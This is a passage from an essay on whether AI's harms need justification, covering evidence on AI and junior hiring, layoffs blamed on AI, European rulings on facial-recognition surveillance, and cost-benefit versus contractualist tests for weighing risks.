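Education is a more serious problem. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the gap, from 18 points to 9, and in a second sample reduced it from 19 to 6, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. More exposed occupations tend to employ more graduates, and graduates make up no more than 35% of the workforce in any of the least exposed ones. This makes it hard to separate the effect of AI from other setbacks for graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But the researchers point out that AI is good at the kind of knowledge people acquire from formal education, so the adjustment may remove part of the effect they are looking for. Both readings are reasonable, and the data are not enough to tell which is right.

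The decline also began too early for ChatGPT to have caused all of it. Exposed occupations did unusually well at the start of the pandemic, and by mid-2020 their relative position for young workers was 13 points above its level in 2018 and 2019. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier gain, mostly before ChatGPT existed. The other 17 are harder to attribute to over-hiring, because a correction should stop once it reaches the old level.

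The size of the gap may also be specific to ADP's clients, which are larger than the average American firm. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in ADP's payroll data but 2.2 points, indistinguishable from zero, in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The two sources gave similar results for professional, information and financial services, and differed mainly in education, health and public administration.

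### Little change in Denmark

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) asked workers whether they used chatbots, rather than inferring their use from their occupations. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations, including accounting, journalism, software development and teaching. They linked the answers to official monthly records of each person's pay and hours up to December 2024, then compared how the earnings of users and non-users had changed since ChatGPT's release.

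Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar workers who neither used them nor were encouraged to, but they had already earned more before chatbots arrived. After adjusting for that, the researchers found that the effect on pay and hours was close to zero, and they could rule out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction. The result was the same for daily users and for people who thought they saved more than an hour a day. Most users spent the time they saved on other tasks, some of them new, such as checking what the chatbot had written.

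Young Danes had also lost ground in several exposed occupations, including software development and customer support. But the share of early-career workers fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that did not. Humlum and Vestergaard calculated that, even on the least favourable reading of their estimates, workplaces that encouraged chatbots could account for 0.14 percentage points of the total fall of about 0.6. This is evidence that chatbots were not the main cause of the decline, though they could have caused up to a quarter of it.

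### How both could be right

The Danish records end in December 2024, and the American gap has grown since. The studies also differ in method, since the American researchers compared occupations and the Danish researchers compared workplaces. Suppose a manufacturer stops sending its brochures to a translation agency because its own staff now translate them with a chatbot. The agency, which has never adopted AI, stops hiring junior translators. Comparing occupations would pick up the loss. Comparing workplaces would record it at a firm that doesn't use chatbots, which would make firms that use them look better.

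Humlum and Vestergaard considered this possibility and argued from a model of the labour market that such spillovers must be small, since the adopting firms had hardly changed their own employment or pay. Their argument is weaker for firms that stop hiring because they expect AI to do the work later. Those firms may not have adopted AI at all, and the researchers themselves suggest that such hiring freezes may explain part of the decline.

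ADP removes firms' names from its data, so nobody can yet run the Danish test on the American payrolls. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of the most exposed young workers fell furthest, by about 19%, in the states that use Claude most. This suggests AI played a part, though such states differ from the rest of the country in other ways. On the present evidence, AI has probably reduced junior hiring in some American white-collar occupations, by an unknown amount, and has not put large numbers of established workers out of a job.

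### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

AI's effect on jobs looks larger in employers' own announcements. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that American employers announce each month and the reasons they give. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 75,321 cuts for November 2026, the most for that month since 2022. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 of them, or 28%, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN. In the first eleven months of the year, they blamed AI for 142,393 cuts, up 160% from the same period of 2025.

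But announced cuts for all reasons were 41% lower than a year earlier. If AI were adding greatly to layoffs, we would expect the total to rise unless other causes had faded. Some did fade, since the 2025 total included very large government cuts. American employers also lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so the AI figure for the whole year is less than 1% of the year's layoffs and dismissals.

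The monthly count of job cuts blamed on AI fluctuates more than the technology does. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) gives the count up to July, which implies that employers blamed AI for fewer than 9,000 cuts in August, September and October combined, before the surge in November. A few large announcements can cause such a surge, and some describe plans that are years away. In November, Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

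Employers have reasons to overstate or understate AI's role in layoffs. A chief executive who says that AI has made 2,000 people unnecessary sounds more competent to investors than one who admits to hiring too many or losing customers. One who fears a union or bad publicity may prefer to talk about "restructuring". In March 2025, New York State added a box to its compulsory layoff notices for employers to tick if automation was a reason. No employer ticked it for at least the first few months, though companies were telling investors at the time how much work AI was saving them. Layoff counts also leave out the people whom firms decided not to hire, and American payroll data suggest that the damage lies there.

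The official jobs figures are also inconclusive. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that forecasters had expected employers to add 90,000 jobs that month. Unemployment nevertheless fell to 4%.

### Losing to a competitor

If some people do lose their jobs, or their first chance of one, to AI, the loss can last for years. Philip Oreopoulos and colleagues found that Canadians who graduated into a recession earned about 9% less at first than they otherwise would have, and took around ten years to catch up. If AI does this, the second premise of the justification argument implies that somebody owes the people affected a justification.

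John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives the classic reason to doubt that displaced workers are wronged. Whoever succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination gains from other people's wasted effort and disappointment. Mill thought society was correct to give the losers no legal or moral right to be spared this kind of suffering. It should step in only when the winner has used means that the general interest forbids, namely "fraud or treachery, and force". On this view, a translator who loses her customers to a chatbot is owed no more than honest dealing by its developer, just as a baker is owed no more by a better shop that takes his customers.

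Mill justifies competition on the grounds that people in general do better when everyone may pursue their aims without worrying about disappointed rivals. This justifies the practice as a whole, so winners don't have to justify their success to each loser. But the argument depends on competition serving the general interest, so it would fail for a kind of competition that left most people worse off.

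Mill also wrote, in his *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), that legislators could have no more legitimate concern than the workers whom machinery had "sacrificed to the gains of their fellow-citizens and of posterity". He thought legislators should slow investment in machines if it ever went fast enough to seriously reduce the funds available to employ labour. So in his view the weaver may have a claim against Parliament, though she has none against the factory owner.

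### Harm through prices

Economists similarly distinguish harm that works through prices from harm done directly. Suppose a translator charges $100 for a brochure and a chatbot brings the going price down to $30. If she carries on at $30, she loses $70 and her customer gains $70. If she finds other work that pays $60 for the same time, she loses only $40, and her customer still gains $70. Her loss is real, but in both cases her customer gains at least as much as she loses.

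If a data centre's generators pollute the air and give a worker asthma, no customer gains what she has lost. Economists call this a technological externality, whereas a loss caused by a change in prices, such as a fall in her wages, is a pecuniary externality. The usual view is that a government should tax or restrain technological externalities, because the polluter ignores real harm, and leave pecuniary ones alone, because they result from prices working as they should.

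The distinction does not consistently favour either the developers' critics or their defenders. When data centres push up the neighbours' electricity bills, that harm also works mainly through prices, since the power companies gain what the neighbours lose. Someone who thinks lost jobs need no justification because they are a price effect should say the same about the higher bills, unless the neighbours are also paying for power lines that only the data centre needs.

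It also has two limits. First, the reassuring result assumes that people can insure themselves against bad luck. Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that when people can't, harm through prices can make the whole economy less efficient. A 22-year-old can't buy insurance against her profession's decline. Second, if the customers gain more than the translator loses, they could compensate her, but that doesn't mean they will, or that she has no complaint if they don't.

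### Does it matter that AI learned from the people it displaces?

Writers, artists and translators can reply that this competition was unfair because developers trained the systems on their work without asking. Even Mill would have sided with a translator if a rival had broken into her office and copied her files.

Two federal judges in San Francisco considered versions of this complaint in June 2025 and reasoned differently. In a case that authors brought against Anthropic, William Alsup held that training a model on lawfully acquired books was fair use. He compared the authors' fear of competition to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many rival books. Vince Chhabria, in a case against Meta, rejected that comparison because no schoolchild can produce countless competing works in a fraction of the time. He ruled for Meta because the authors had offered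 too little evidence of market harm, but he suggested that others might win. Anthropic later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, for copies it had downloaded from pirate libraries, not for lost work.

This reply seems sound, but it supports a complaint about taking people's work without permission rather than about displacing workers. An author whose book a developer took without permission has the same complaint even if her sales go up. A school-leaver who would have got a job in a call centre has lost something, but has probably never published anything a developer could take. If the reply succeeds, a justification would require developers to get consent from the people whose work went into the system, or to pay them, and most of the young workers in the payroll data would get nothing.

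It does help the fourth premise of the justification argument, since this wrong lies in the training itself.

### The handloom weavers

Another reply is that ordinary competition harms a few people at a time, while a new machine can ruin a whole trade at once. A baker whose shop fails can still work at another bakery. But when a machine does what everyone in an occupation knows how to do, their skill loses its value everywhere.

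The standard example is the British handloom weavers, who wove cotton cloth at home until factories with power looms replaced them. George Henry Wood's *The History of Wages in the Cotton Trade during the Past Hundred Years* (1910) puts their average earnings at about 20 shillings a week in 1806, a little over 8 in 1820 and about 6 in the early 1830s. Prices also fell after the Napoleonic Wars, so their purchasing power fell less than their wages, but still severely. Cloth became much cheaper for everyone else, and the new factory jobs went largely to women and young people rather than to the men who had lost their work.

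Even here, it is hard to say how much of the harm the power loom caused. Britain had only about 14,000 power looms in 1820, against some 240,000 handloom weavers, yet the weavers' earnings had already fallen by more than half. Duncan Bythell, in *The Handloom Weavers* (1969), blamed much of the early fall on overcrowding in a trade that people could learn quickly. The power loom then removed any prospect of recovery. Many weavers stayed on for decades at wages they could barely live on, and only around 1850 had the trade shrunk to a remnant.

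So far, young Americans in exposed occupations have had the opposite experience: there are fewer jobs, but base pay has held steady. This may be easier to bear, since someone who never enters a declining trade can train for another, which a fifty-year-old weaver could not do. It is also harder to see, because people don't petition lawmakers about jobs they were never offered.

The weavers repeatedly petitioned for a legal minimum wage. Parliament refused in 1808 and again in the 1830s, and in 1841 a royal commission advised against interfering with wages, in a report written largely by the economist Nassau Senior. The commissioners may have been right that a minimum wage would only have hastened the end of hand weaving. But the weavers had little say and got very little help, and it is hard to believe that cheap cotton shirts were an adequate answer to their complaint.

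If concentrated loss creates a claim, the people who face it need warning, time and some influence over the pace of change. American law provides a little of this through the federal WARN Act, which requires most employers with 100 or more workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff or plant closure. Sixty days is enough to start looking for a similar job, but not to learn a new occupation. On this view, a justification would include longer notice and real bargaining over how employers introduce AI. This requirement would restrain wider deployment, but it would restrain the training of new models only if measures at deployment could not slow the losses enough.

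### Who owes the transition?

Others accept that displaced workers have a claim but think society, rather than the developer, should meet it. The gains from cheaper translation go mostly to the people who buy translations. A developer usually can't tell whom its model has displaced, and a company that compensated everyone would lose business to one that did not. It would also be odd to help a clerk who loses her job to AI but not one who loses hers to imports or a recession.

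On this view, the justification is a working system of support, and the evidence on such systems is mixed. From 1962, the American Trade Adjustment Assistance programme helped workers who had lost their jobs to imports, mainly by paying for retraining and extending their unemployment benefits. A 2012 evaluation for the Department of Labor found that participants were earning less than similar workers four years later, partly because they had spent so long in training. Benjamin Hyman compared workers whose cases went to more lenient investigators with those whose cases went to stricter ones, and found instead that the programme raised earnings by about $50,000 over ten years. His method better accounts for the possibility that the people who enter such programmes have the worst prospects to begin with.

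The same programme also offered wage insurance. A worker over 50 who took a lower-paid job could receive half the difference in pay for up to two years, up to a total of $10,000. This rewards people for going back to work quickly and doesn't require anyone to guess which skills employers will want. Congress let the programme's authority to accept new workers lapse in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released.

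All these policies take effect when someone loses a job. If AI mainly reduces hiring, most of the people it harms will never receive a layoff notice or qualify for retraining as displaced workers. Support for them would need a different form, such as subsidies for firms that take on trainees, and would also benefit many people whom AI had not affected.

If society owes displaced workers support during the transition, a developer does not have to stop while society decides whether to provide it, and the third premise of the justification argument fails for lost jobs. But society may not provide it. A developer that knows there is no support, and lobbies against the taxes that would fund it, cannot very convincingly tell a displaced worker that Congress is responsible for helping her.

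### What the video game actors negotiated

Some workers have won terms directly from the companies that use AI. Video game performers in the American union SAG-AFTRA went on strike in July 2024, largely over AI. In July 2025, about 95% of those voting approved a new contract. It requires game companies to get a performer's consent for a digital replica of their voice or movements, and to disclose how they intend to use it. Performers can suspend their consent to new material during a strike, so that employers can't replace them with replicas of their own voices.

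This contract comes closer than any of the public programmes to a justification that workers could accept or reject. The company must explain itself to the affected worker beforehand, and the worker can refuse. But the contract binds only the studios that use the technology, so the developers who train the models can continue. It also depends on a union that could stop production for almost a year, whereas graduates looking for their first jobs cannot strike.

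## When have courts found AI surveillance justified?

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, and a public body that interferes with it must be able to justify the interference in court. This gives a shopper who walks past a police camera in Europe a legal protection that displaced workers lack. However, she can't refuse the surveillance in the way that video game performers can now refuse to let a studio copy their voices.

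It takes very little to trigger this duty. In 2019, English judges held that police interfere with a person's private life when software measures her face, even if it deletes the measurements a moment later. She doesn't have to prove any loss. The second premise of the justification argument is already law for surveillance by European public bodies.

### The four steps of the proportionality test

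Judges apply the proportionality test to decide whether an interference was justified. For example, the police might want to scan the faces of everyone entering a football ground and compare them with a list of banned fans.

1. Lawful basis: the police need a legal power to scan people, and published rules must limit how they use it. The scheme would fail here if officers could add anyone they liked to the list.
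2. Legitimate aim: Article 8 lists the acceptable aims, which include public safety, preventing crime and the country's economic well-being. Keeping violent fans out would qualify.
3. Necessity: the scanning must serve a "pressing social need", and no less intrusive method should work about as well. It might fail if stewards could simply check names against tickets.
4. Fair balance: a necessary measure can still cost people too much privacy for what it achieves. Scanning 50,000 people to catch one man who once threw a plastic cup might fail here.

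An interference that fails any step is unlawful. The European Court of Human Rights often combines the last two steps by asking whether the measure was "necessary in a democratic society".

In three leading European cases on AI surveillance, the authorities lost each case at a different step of the legal test. None lost for lack of a legitimate aim, since almost any government can say it is preventing crime or protecting public money.

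### South Wales: no clear rules

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, complained that South Wales Police had scanned his face twice in Cardiff, on a shopping street in December 2017 and outside a defence exhibition the following March. Cameras on a police van sent images to software that turned each passing face into a set of numbers and compared it with a watchlist of several hundred people. If the similarity score passed a threshold, the software alerted an officer; otherwise, it deleted the facial data immediately. On the shopping street it produced ten alerts, eight of them correct, and the police made two arrests.

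In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the force's use of live facial recognition interfered with privacy in a way that was not in accordance with the law, because its policies did not make clear who could go on a watchlist or where officers could use the cameras. One document allowed watchlists to include "other persons where intelligence is required", which could mean anyone who interested the police.

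The judges considered fair balance although they did not need to, and Bridges lost on that point. They thought the effect on him was negligible and did not carry more weight because other people had experienced the same thing. They said the balance was not "a question of simple multiplication". Yet the force may have scanned around 500,000 faces in 2017 and 2018. If judges always reasoned this way, a practice that affected each person only slightly could never fail the fair balance test, however many people it affected. The judges accepted, though, that a court might have to weigh the effect on everyone if somebody challenged a general policy rather than two particular deployments.

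Bridges also won on equality law, which requires public bodies to consider how their policies may affect people of different races and sexes. South Wales Police had never checked whether the software misidentified women or ethnic minorities more often. An officer pointed out that 98.5% of the people it had wrongly flagged were white, but nobody knew the racial mix of the crowds. The manufacturer, NEC, would not release details of the faces it had trained the software on. The judges found NEC's secrecy understandable, but held that it did not excuse the police from checking.

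Bridges won only a declaration that the police had acted unlawfully. The force later resumed using live facial recognition under new policies, and the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, rewrote its policy in 2024.

Shaun Thompson, a community worker, and Silkie Carlo, a campaigner, challenged the new London policy. In February 2024, officers had stopped Thompson near London Bridge because the software had matched him to his brother, who was on a watchlist. The officers doubted the match but still made him prove his identity, and they threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. The force later agreed to pay him a settlement.

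Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, upheld the Metropolitan Police's policy on live facial recognition. The policy allows its use in hotspots for crime or missing persons, to protect public events and important infrastructure, and at places where intelligence suggests a particular wanted person will be. It also sets out who may go on each watchlist. The judges concluded that these rules prevented arbitrary decisions, so the policy passed the first step.

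The court found only that the Metropolitan Police had clear enough rules. It did not decide whether the scanning was necessary or struck a fair balance, because the claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate. The judges stressed that they were not concerned with the technology's merits. The force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* nevertheless quotes its head, Sir Mark Rowley, as saying that the judgment "confirms that the Met is right".

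Page (2026) similarly argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered, including whether police may install permanent cameras. The judges declined to consider this because it would "involve speculation", although the Met had just finished a six-month trial of fixed cameras in Croydon.

### Moscow: no pressing need

In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of an arrested activist holding a protest banner. Police found pictures of him on the messaging service Telegram, identified him within two days and arrested him at a station a week after the protest. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283, for failing to notify the authorities in advance.

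Glukhin could not prove that the police had used facial recognition, because Russian law did not require them to keep a record of it. The European judges inferred its use from how quickly the police identified him and from the government's failure to offer another explanation. His complaint about facial recognition depended on that inference, and people under secret surveillance often have even less evidence than he did.

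In *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held that live facial recognition requires "the highest level of justification". It found no pressing need to track down Glukhin, a peaceful protester who had blocked nobody's way and damaged nothing. The court also had "strong doubts" that Russia's rules were clear enough, but it decided the case on necessity. It said that using the technology against peaceful protesters could deter other people from protesting, and awarded Glukhin €9,800 plus legal costs.

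The ruling did not end the practice or improve the rules. Russia had left the Convention in 2022 and does not carry out such judgments. By then, Moscow had more than 220,000 cameras with live facial recognition.

The judges in *Glukhin v. Russia* also declined to say whether facial recognition could be justified in general. According to Cocito (2024), the court found the technology highly intrusive but not inconsistent with fundamental rights. In a case note quoted on the blog barnoldlaw (2023), the legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute accused the court of "procedural fetishism" and argued that its focus on safeguards makes mass surveillance look legitimate.

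After the Bridges ruling, British police wrote better rules and then scanned far more faces, which gives her some support. But rules about who may go on a watchlist do protect people. For example, people can be put on a London crime-hotspot watchlist for offences such as theft, violence and fraud, but not for protesting without notice.

### The Netherlands: a secret formula

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for possible benefit or tax fraud. It combined government records on work, tax, property, housing, benefits and much else. The software assigned points for signs of possible fraud, with more points for rarer signs, and flagged anyone whose total passed a cut-off. The government gave the example of a person who rented several lock-up garages and registered several vehicles in a short time. An analyst reviewed the flagged cases and could file a "risk report", which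 could stay on a register for two years without the person knowing.

In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), The Hague District Court accepted both the aim and the need. The government estimated social security fraud at €153 million and welfare fraud at between €500 million and €1 billion. The claimants replied that SyRI had not worked, but the judges held that the government did not have to prove in advance that it would. This was generous, because a system that doesn't detect fraud can hardly be necessary, however much fraud there is.

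SyRI failed at the last step mainly because the government would not disclose which signs the system counted, how it scored them or how the formula had been tested. A person under suspicion could not challenge the reasoning, and the judges could not check it. Nor could anyone tell whether the formula picked out people for being poor or having an immigrant background, which was a serious worry because the government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. The court also objected that no independent body reviewed each project before it began.

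On this view, a justification must include reasons that other people can check. That standard would be hard to meet for many newer AI systems, because even their developers cannot fully explain a particular output. But the judges did not rule out that other safeguards could make up for a lack of insight into the formula.

The court held that the rules authorising SyRI did not bind the organisations that had won the case or the people they represented. It refused to order the government to publish the formula or delete the data. The government did not appeal, and it stopped using SyRI. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a broader law on data sharing between agencies, which opponents nicknamed "Super SyRI".

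### What the London figures show

British police now publish fairly detailed results from live facial recognition. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) attributes 962 arrests to the force's live cameras in the year to September 2025. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that the cameras scanned more than three million faces over the same period and produced ten false alerts, none of which led to an arrest. For the whole of 2025, the South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition* gives 3.5 million faces and 1,010 arrests, or about three arrests for every 10,000 faces. The Met counted 12 false alerts that year and again said none had led to an arrest.

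The people arrested include suspected rapists and men wanted for domestic abuse, so the benefit is real. But the number of arrests overstates it, because officers would have caught some of these people anyway. The Met also credits the cameras with reducing crime. UKPOL's *Met Police Says Facial Recognition Pilot Helped Arrest Wanted Offenders* reports 173 arrests during the Croydon trial and a 10.5% fall in crime compared with the same months a year earlier. Crime might have fallen without the cameras, so this comparison can't show how much of the fall they caused.

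Counting only wrongful arrests also understates the harm. Officers detained Thompson and threatened to arrest him, though they never did, and he says he now fears being misidentified again.

Eight of the ten false alerts in the year to September 2025 involved black people. The Met said that the sample was very small and that any imbalance was not statistically significant. But chance is a poor explanation unless most of the people scanned were black. Only about one Londoner in seven is black, and even if half of those scanned had been, eight or more of the ten false alerts would involve black people only about one time in 18. Even if the software treats all races equally, as the Met says independent tests found at the settings it uses, a watchlist with many black faces would produce more false matches with black passers-by.

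### Why rare targets produce false alerts

Early systems made many more mistakes. Between June 2017 and June 2018, South Wales Police's cameras produced 290 alerts, and 208 of them (72%) were false. The force's procedures allowed at most one false alert per 1,000 faces.

Suppose 100,000 people walk past such a camera. Fifty of them are on the watchlist, and the software recognises 40 of those. If it wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the other 99,950 people, it produces about 100 false alerts. The officers therefore receive about 140 alerts, 71% of them false, even though the software is correct for 99.9% of the people who are not on the list. If only five people were on the list and the software recognised four, 96% of the alerts would be false.

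The Met's recent rate is far lower, at about one false alert for every 300,000 faces. With 50 wanted people in the same crowd, fewer than 1% of alerts would be false. But if nobody in the crowd is on the list, any alert is false, even with very accurate software. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) describes a pilot in which the British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces. The error rate per face was about the same as the Met's, but the only alert was false.

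A small sample can also make a system look more accurate than it is. Sussex Police called their cameras "100 percent" accurate after 180,000 scans and 61 correct alerts, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. At the Met's error rate, a force would more likely than not complete 180,000 scans without a false alert.

### Wrongful arrests in the United States

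The best-documented wrongful arrests come from a different use of the technology. American detectives often compare a still from a security camera with millions of stored photographs, such as mugshots or driving licence pictures. The software returns the most similar faces even if the culprit is not in the database. An innocent person among the results may look so much like the culprit that a witness also picks him out of a line-up, and the police can mistake this for independent confirmation.

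In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours after a false face match linked him to stolen watches. The city paid him $300,000 in 2024 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest people based on a face match alone. In January 2025, the *Washington Post* counted at least eight such wrongful arrests nationwide, mostly of black people. Later that year, Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail after police in Fargo, North Dakota, matched her to a bank fraud suspect. Her bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time.

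These are small numbers for a large country, but the true total is probably higher, because police do not always tell defendants that a face search led to them. Officers could easily have prevented most of these arrests by first checking where the suspect was on the day of the crime. So the cases strongly support restricting how police use matches, but they are a weaker argument for stopping the development of more accurate software.

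### Expansion in 2026

Governments expanded facial recognition in 2026 while these questions remained open. In January the British government said it would increase the number of live facial recognition vans from 10 to 50 and make them available to every police force in England and Wales. The Croydon cameras scanned 470,000 faces during their trial, with one false alert, and the Met is keeping them in regular use, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*.

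US immigration officers use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to scan people's faces in the street and search government databases for their names and immigration status. Illinois and Chicago said in a January 2026 lawsuit that officers had used it more than 100,000 times. According to an internal document published by the news site 404 Media, people could not refuse a scan, and the government would keep the photographs for 15 years, including those of citizens. In one Oregon case, officers scanned a woman twice and the app gave two different wrong names.

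American courts do not apply a general proportionality test. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but judges have often held that people have little claim to privacy in what they show in public or hand over to companies. If police scan an American in the street, she may therefore have no way to make the government explain why the scan was necessary.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

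Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department in early 2026 also concerned the limits of American privacy law. The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but the company insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the law had not kept up with the technology. Agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing from data brokers without a warrant, and AI could assemble those records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, for millions of people at once.

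The department replied that it had no interest in illegal mass surveillance and that a supplier should not dictate what the armed forces may lawfully do. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

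The department was offering to meet the first step of the proportionality test, a lawful basis. Anthropic was worried about surveillance that would have a lawful basis but might fail on necessity or fair balance, which no American court would examine. The department was right that it is odd for a private company to limit a government's powers. But if neither Congress nor the courts consider whether such surveillance is necessary, that may only happen when a supplier negotiates its contract.

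### One use at a time

Even where courts apply the proportionality test, they judge how a particular public body used a system. Police in Cardiff scanned crowds with NEC's software, and the Metropolitan Police in London has also used NEC's algorithm. In January 2026, a US government inventory named NEC as the supplier of Mobile Fortify. British judges can rule on how police use NEC's software in Cardiff or London, but not on how immigration officers use it in Chicago. None of the European rulings required NEC to justify training the software.

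Bridges could not have sued NEC under Article 8, because the Convention binds states rather than companies. A legislature can go further and prohibit a whole class of uses. The European Union has done this, with exceptions, for live facial recognition by police in public places, but that rule, too, restricts use rather than development.

The test would be difficult to extend to development, because judges need a specific aim before they can ask whether a measure is necessary or excessive. The police in Cardiff were looking for particular people on particular days. A company training a more accurate face-recognition model does not know whether its customers will use it to find a missing child or a protester with a cardboard figure. A general-purpose model such as Claude has even more possible uses, and a court would have to decide which of them to count before it could weigh the harm of training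 the model against the benefit.

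## Can benefits to some justify harms to others?

Anyone weighing an AI system's harms against its benefits must first decide whether a benefit to one person can make up for harm to another. When critics ask for the justification that the second premise requires, developers usually reply that their product helps far more people than it hurts. Economists and philosophers have several tests for whether that justifies the harm, and the tests give different answers even when everyone agrees on the facts.

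Suppose a chatbot saves each of its 100 million users about an hour of paperwork a year, worth $10 to each of them. Occasionally it gives a landlord bad advice about a gas boiler. The landlord follows the advice, the boiler leaks carbon monoxide, and a tenant who has never used the chatbot suffers lasting brain damage. Twenty million such tenants each face a one-in-a-million risk of this every year, so about 20 are injured annually. Suppose too, generously to the developer, that $5 million would leave a victim no worse off than if the accident had never happened. The landlords share the blame, but we can set them aside and ask what the developer could say to the 20 tenants.

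### Adding up gains and losses

The simplest test compares total benefit with total harm. The users gain $1 billion a year and the tenants lose $100 million, so the chatbot passes easily and would still pass with 190 victims.

This test gives everyone's interests equal weight, and a regulator could apply it with a spreadsheet. But it makes the tenants' complaint depend on how many people use the chatbot. If only 5 million people used it and 20 tenants still suffered brain damage, the benefit would be $50 million and the chatbot would fail the test, even though the tenants' injuries would be the same.

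Hansson objected that such comparisons leave out who gets the benefit and who runs the risk. His example was a polluting factory in Sweden. The country's gain from the factory may outweigh the ill health its pollution causes, but the neighbours bear the whole health risk and receive only a small share of the money.

People who reject this test need some other way to decide which risks are acceptable. Fried (2012) argued in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts* that they had none. In her view, legal philosophers who think accident law is about justice rather than general welfare had explained who should pay for a wrongful act, but had said little about what makes an act wrongful. When they did suggest a criterion, she could not tell it apart from weighing costs against benefits. She concluded that cost-benefit analysis was "the only game in town" for useful but risky activities.

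### Could the winners pay the losers?

A change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, if the people who gain from it could compensate those who lose and still be better off. This case passes, because a payment of $1 from each user would raise the $100 million and leave each user with $9 of the benefit. The test avoids comparing a tenant's suffering with a user's convenience, because it uses only the amount of money each would pay or accept.

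But the test doesn't require anyone to pay compensation, so the tenants may get nothing, like the translator who loses her customers to a chatbot. The test is also easier to pass when the victims are poor, since poor people tend to accept less money for the same risk. Hicks thought that if governments followed the test consistently, nearly everyone would be better off in the long run, because people who lose from one decision would gain from others. This is plausible for small losses, but gains such as cheaper train fares are unlikely to make up for a tenant's brain damage.

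The Pareto test is much stricter. A change passes only if it makes someone better off and no one worse off. The chatbot fails unless the users actually pay enough to make up for the injury. But almost every other change fails too, including the opening of a better bakery that takes customers from an old one across the road.

Hansson noticed that experts apply the strict Pareto test in some places and the lax Kaldor-Hicks test in others. Economists use the Pareto test to object when a government takes money from rich people to help a poor woman. Risk analysts let the same rich people expose her to danger against her will, as long as they gain enough from it. The comparison is a little unfair to economists, who routinely use the Kaldor-Hicks test too, but it is a good point against anyone who changes tests depending on who loses.

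His own rule is that a risk must normally be in the interest of the person exposed to it, but the benefit to her can be indirect. A risk can satisfy the rule by being part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Considered on its own, the chatbot fails this test because the tenants gain nothing from it.

The developer could reply that the relevant system is larger than one chatbot, and that tenants benefit when their doctors use AI. This may be true, but the system can't be defined too broadly. If it includes all modern technology, nearly everyone benefits and the rule would permit almost any risk. A reasonable version of the rule would require the developer to show that the tenants gain from the kind of product that endangers them, and that the same people don't keep bearing the risks while others get the benefits.

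### The person with the most to lose

Contractualism is the most developed alternative to cost-benefit analysis. T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) sets out the theory, which holds that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles that no one could reasonably reject. People can reasonably object to a principle only because of what it does to someone in their own position, so they can't add other people's complaints to their own. Nor can they reasonably reject a principle for burdening them if every alternative would burden someone else much more.

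*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) discusses Scanlon's best-known example, in which a worker named Jones is lying on the floor of a television transmitter room, receiving extremely painful electric shocks. His colleagues can save him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for about fifteen minutes. They should do so no matter how many millions are watching, because no viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as his.

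Contractualists refuse to add up the viewers' complaints because nobody experiences the total. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) quotes C. S. Lewis's point that if two people in a room have toothache, no one there feels twice the pain. Similarly, the chatbot saves 100 million hours of paperwork in total, but no one would lose more than an hour if it were withdrawn. If the developer knew in advance which 20 tenants would suffer brain damage, contractualism would clearly forbid going ahead.

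The developer doesn't know, and contractualists disagree about what difference that makes. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) explains the disagreement with a case about air travel. Ten million people live under flight paths and never fly. Parts occasionally fall off aircraft, and each of these people has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of being severely injured by the debris. We would expect about ten victims, and if the risks are independent, the chance of none is about one in 22,000. One victim is Jeb, an Amish farmer who loses his left arm.

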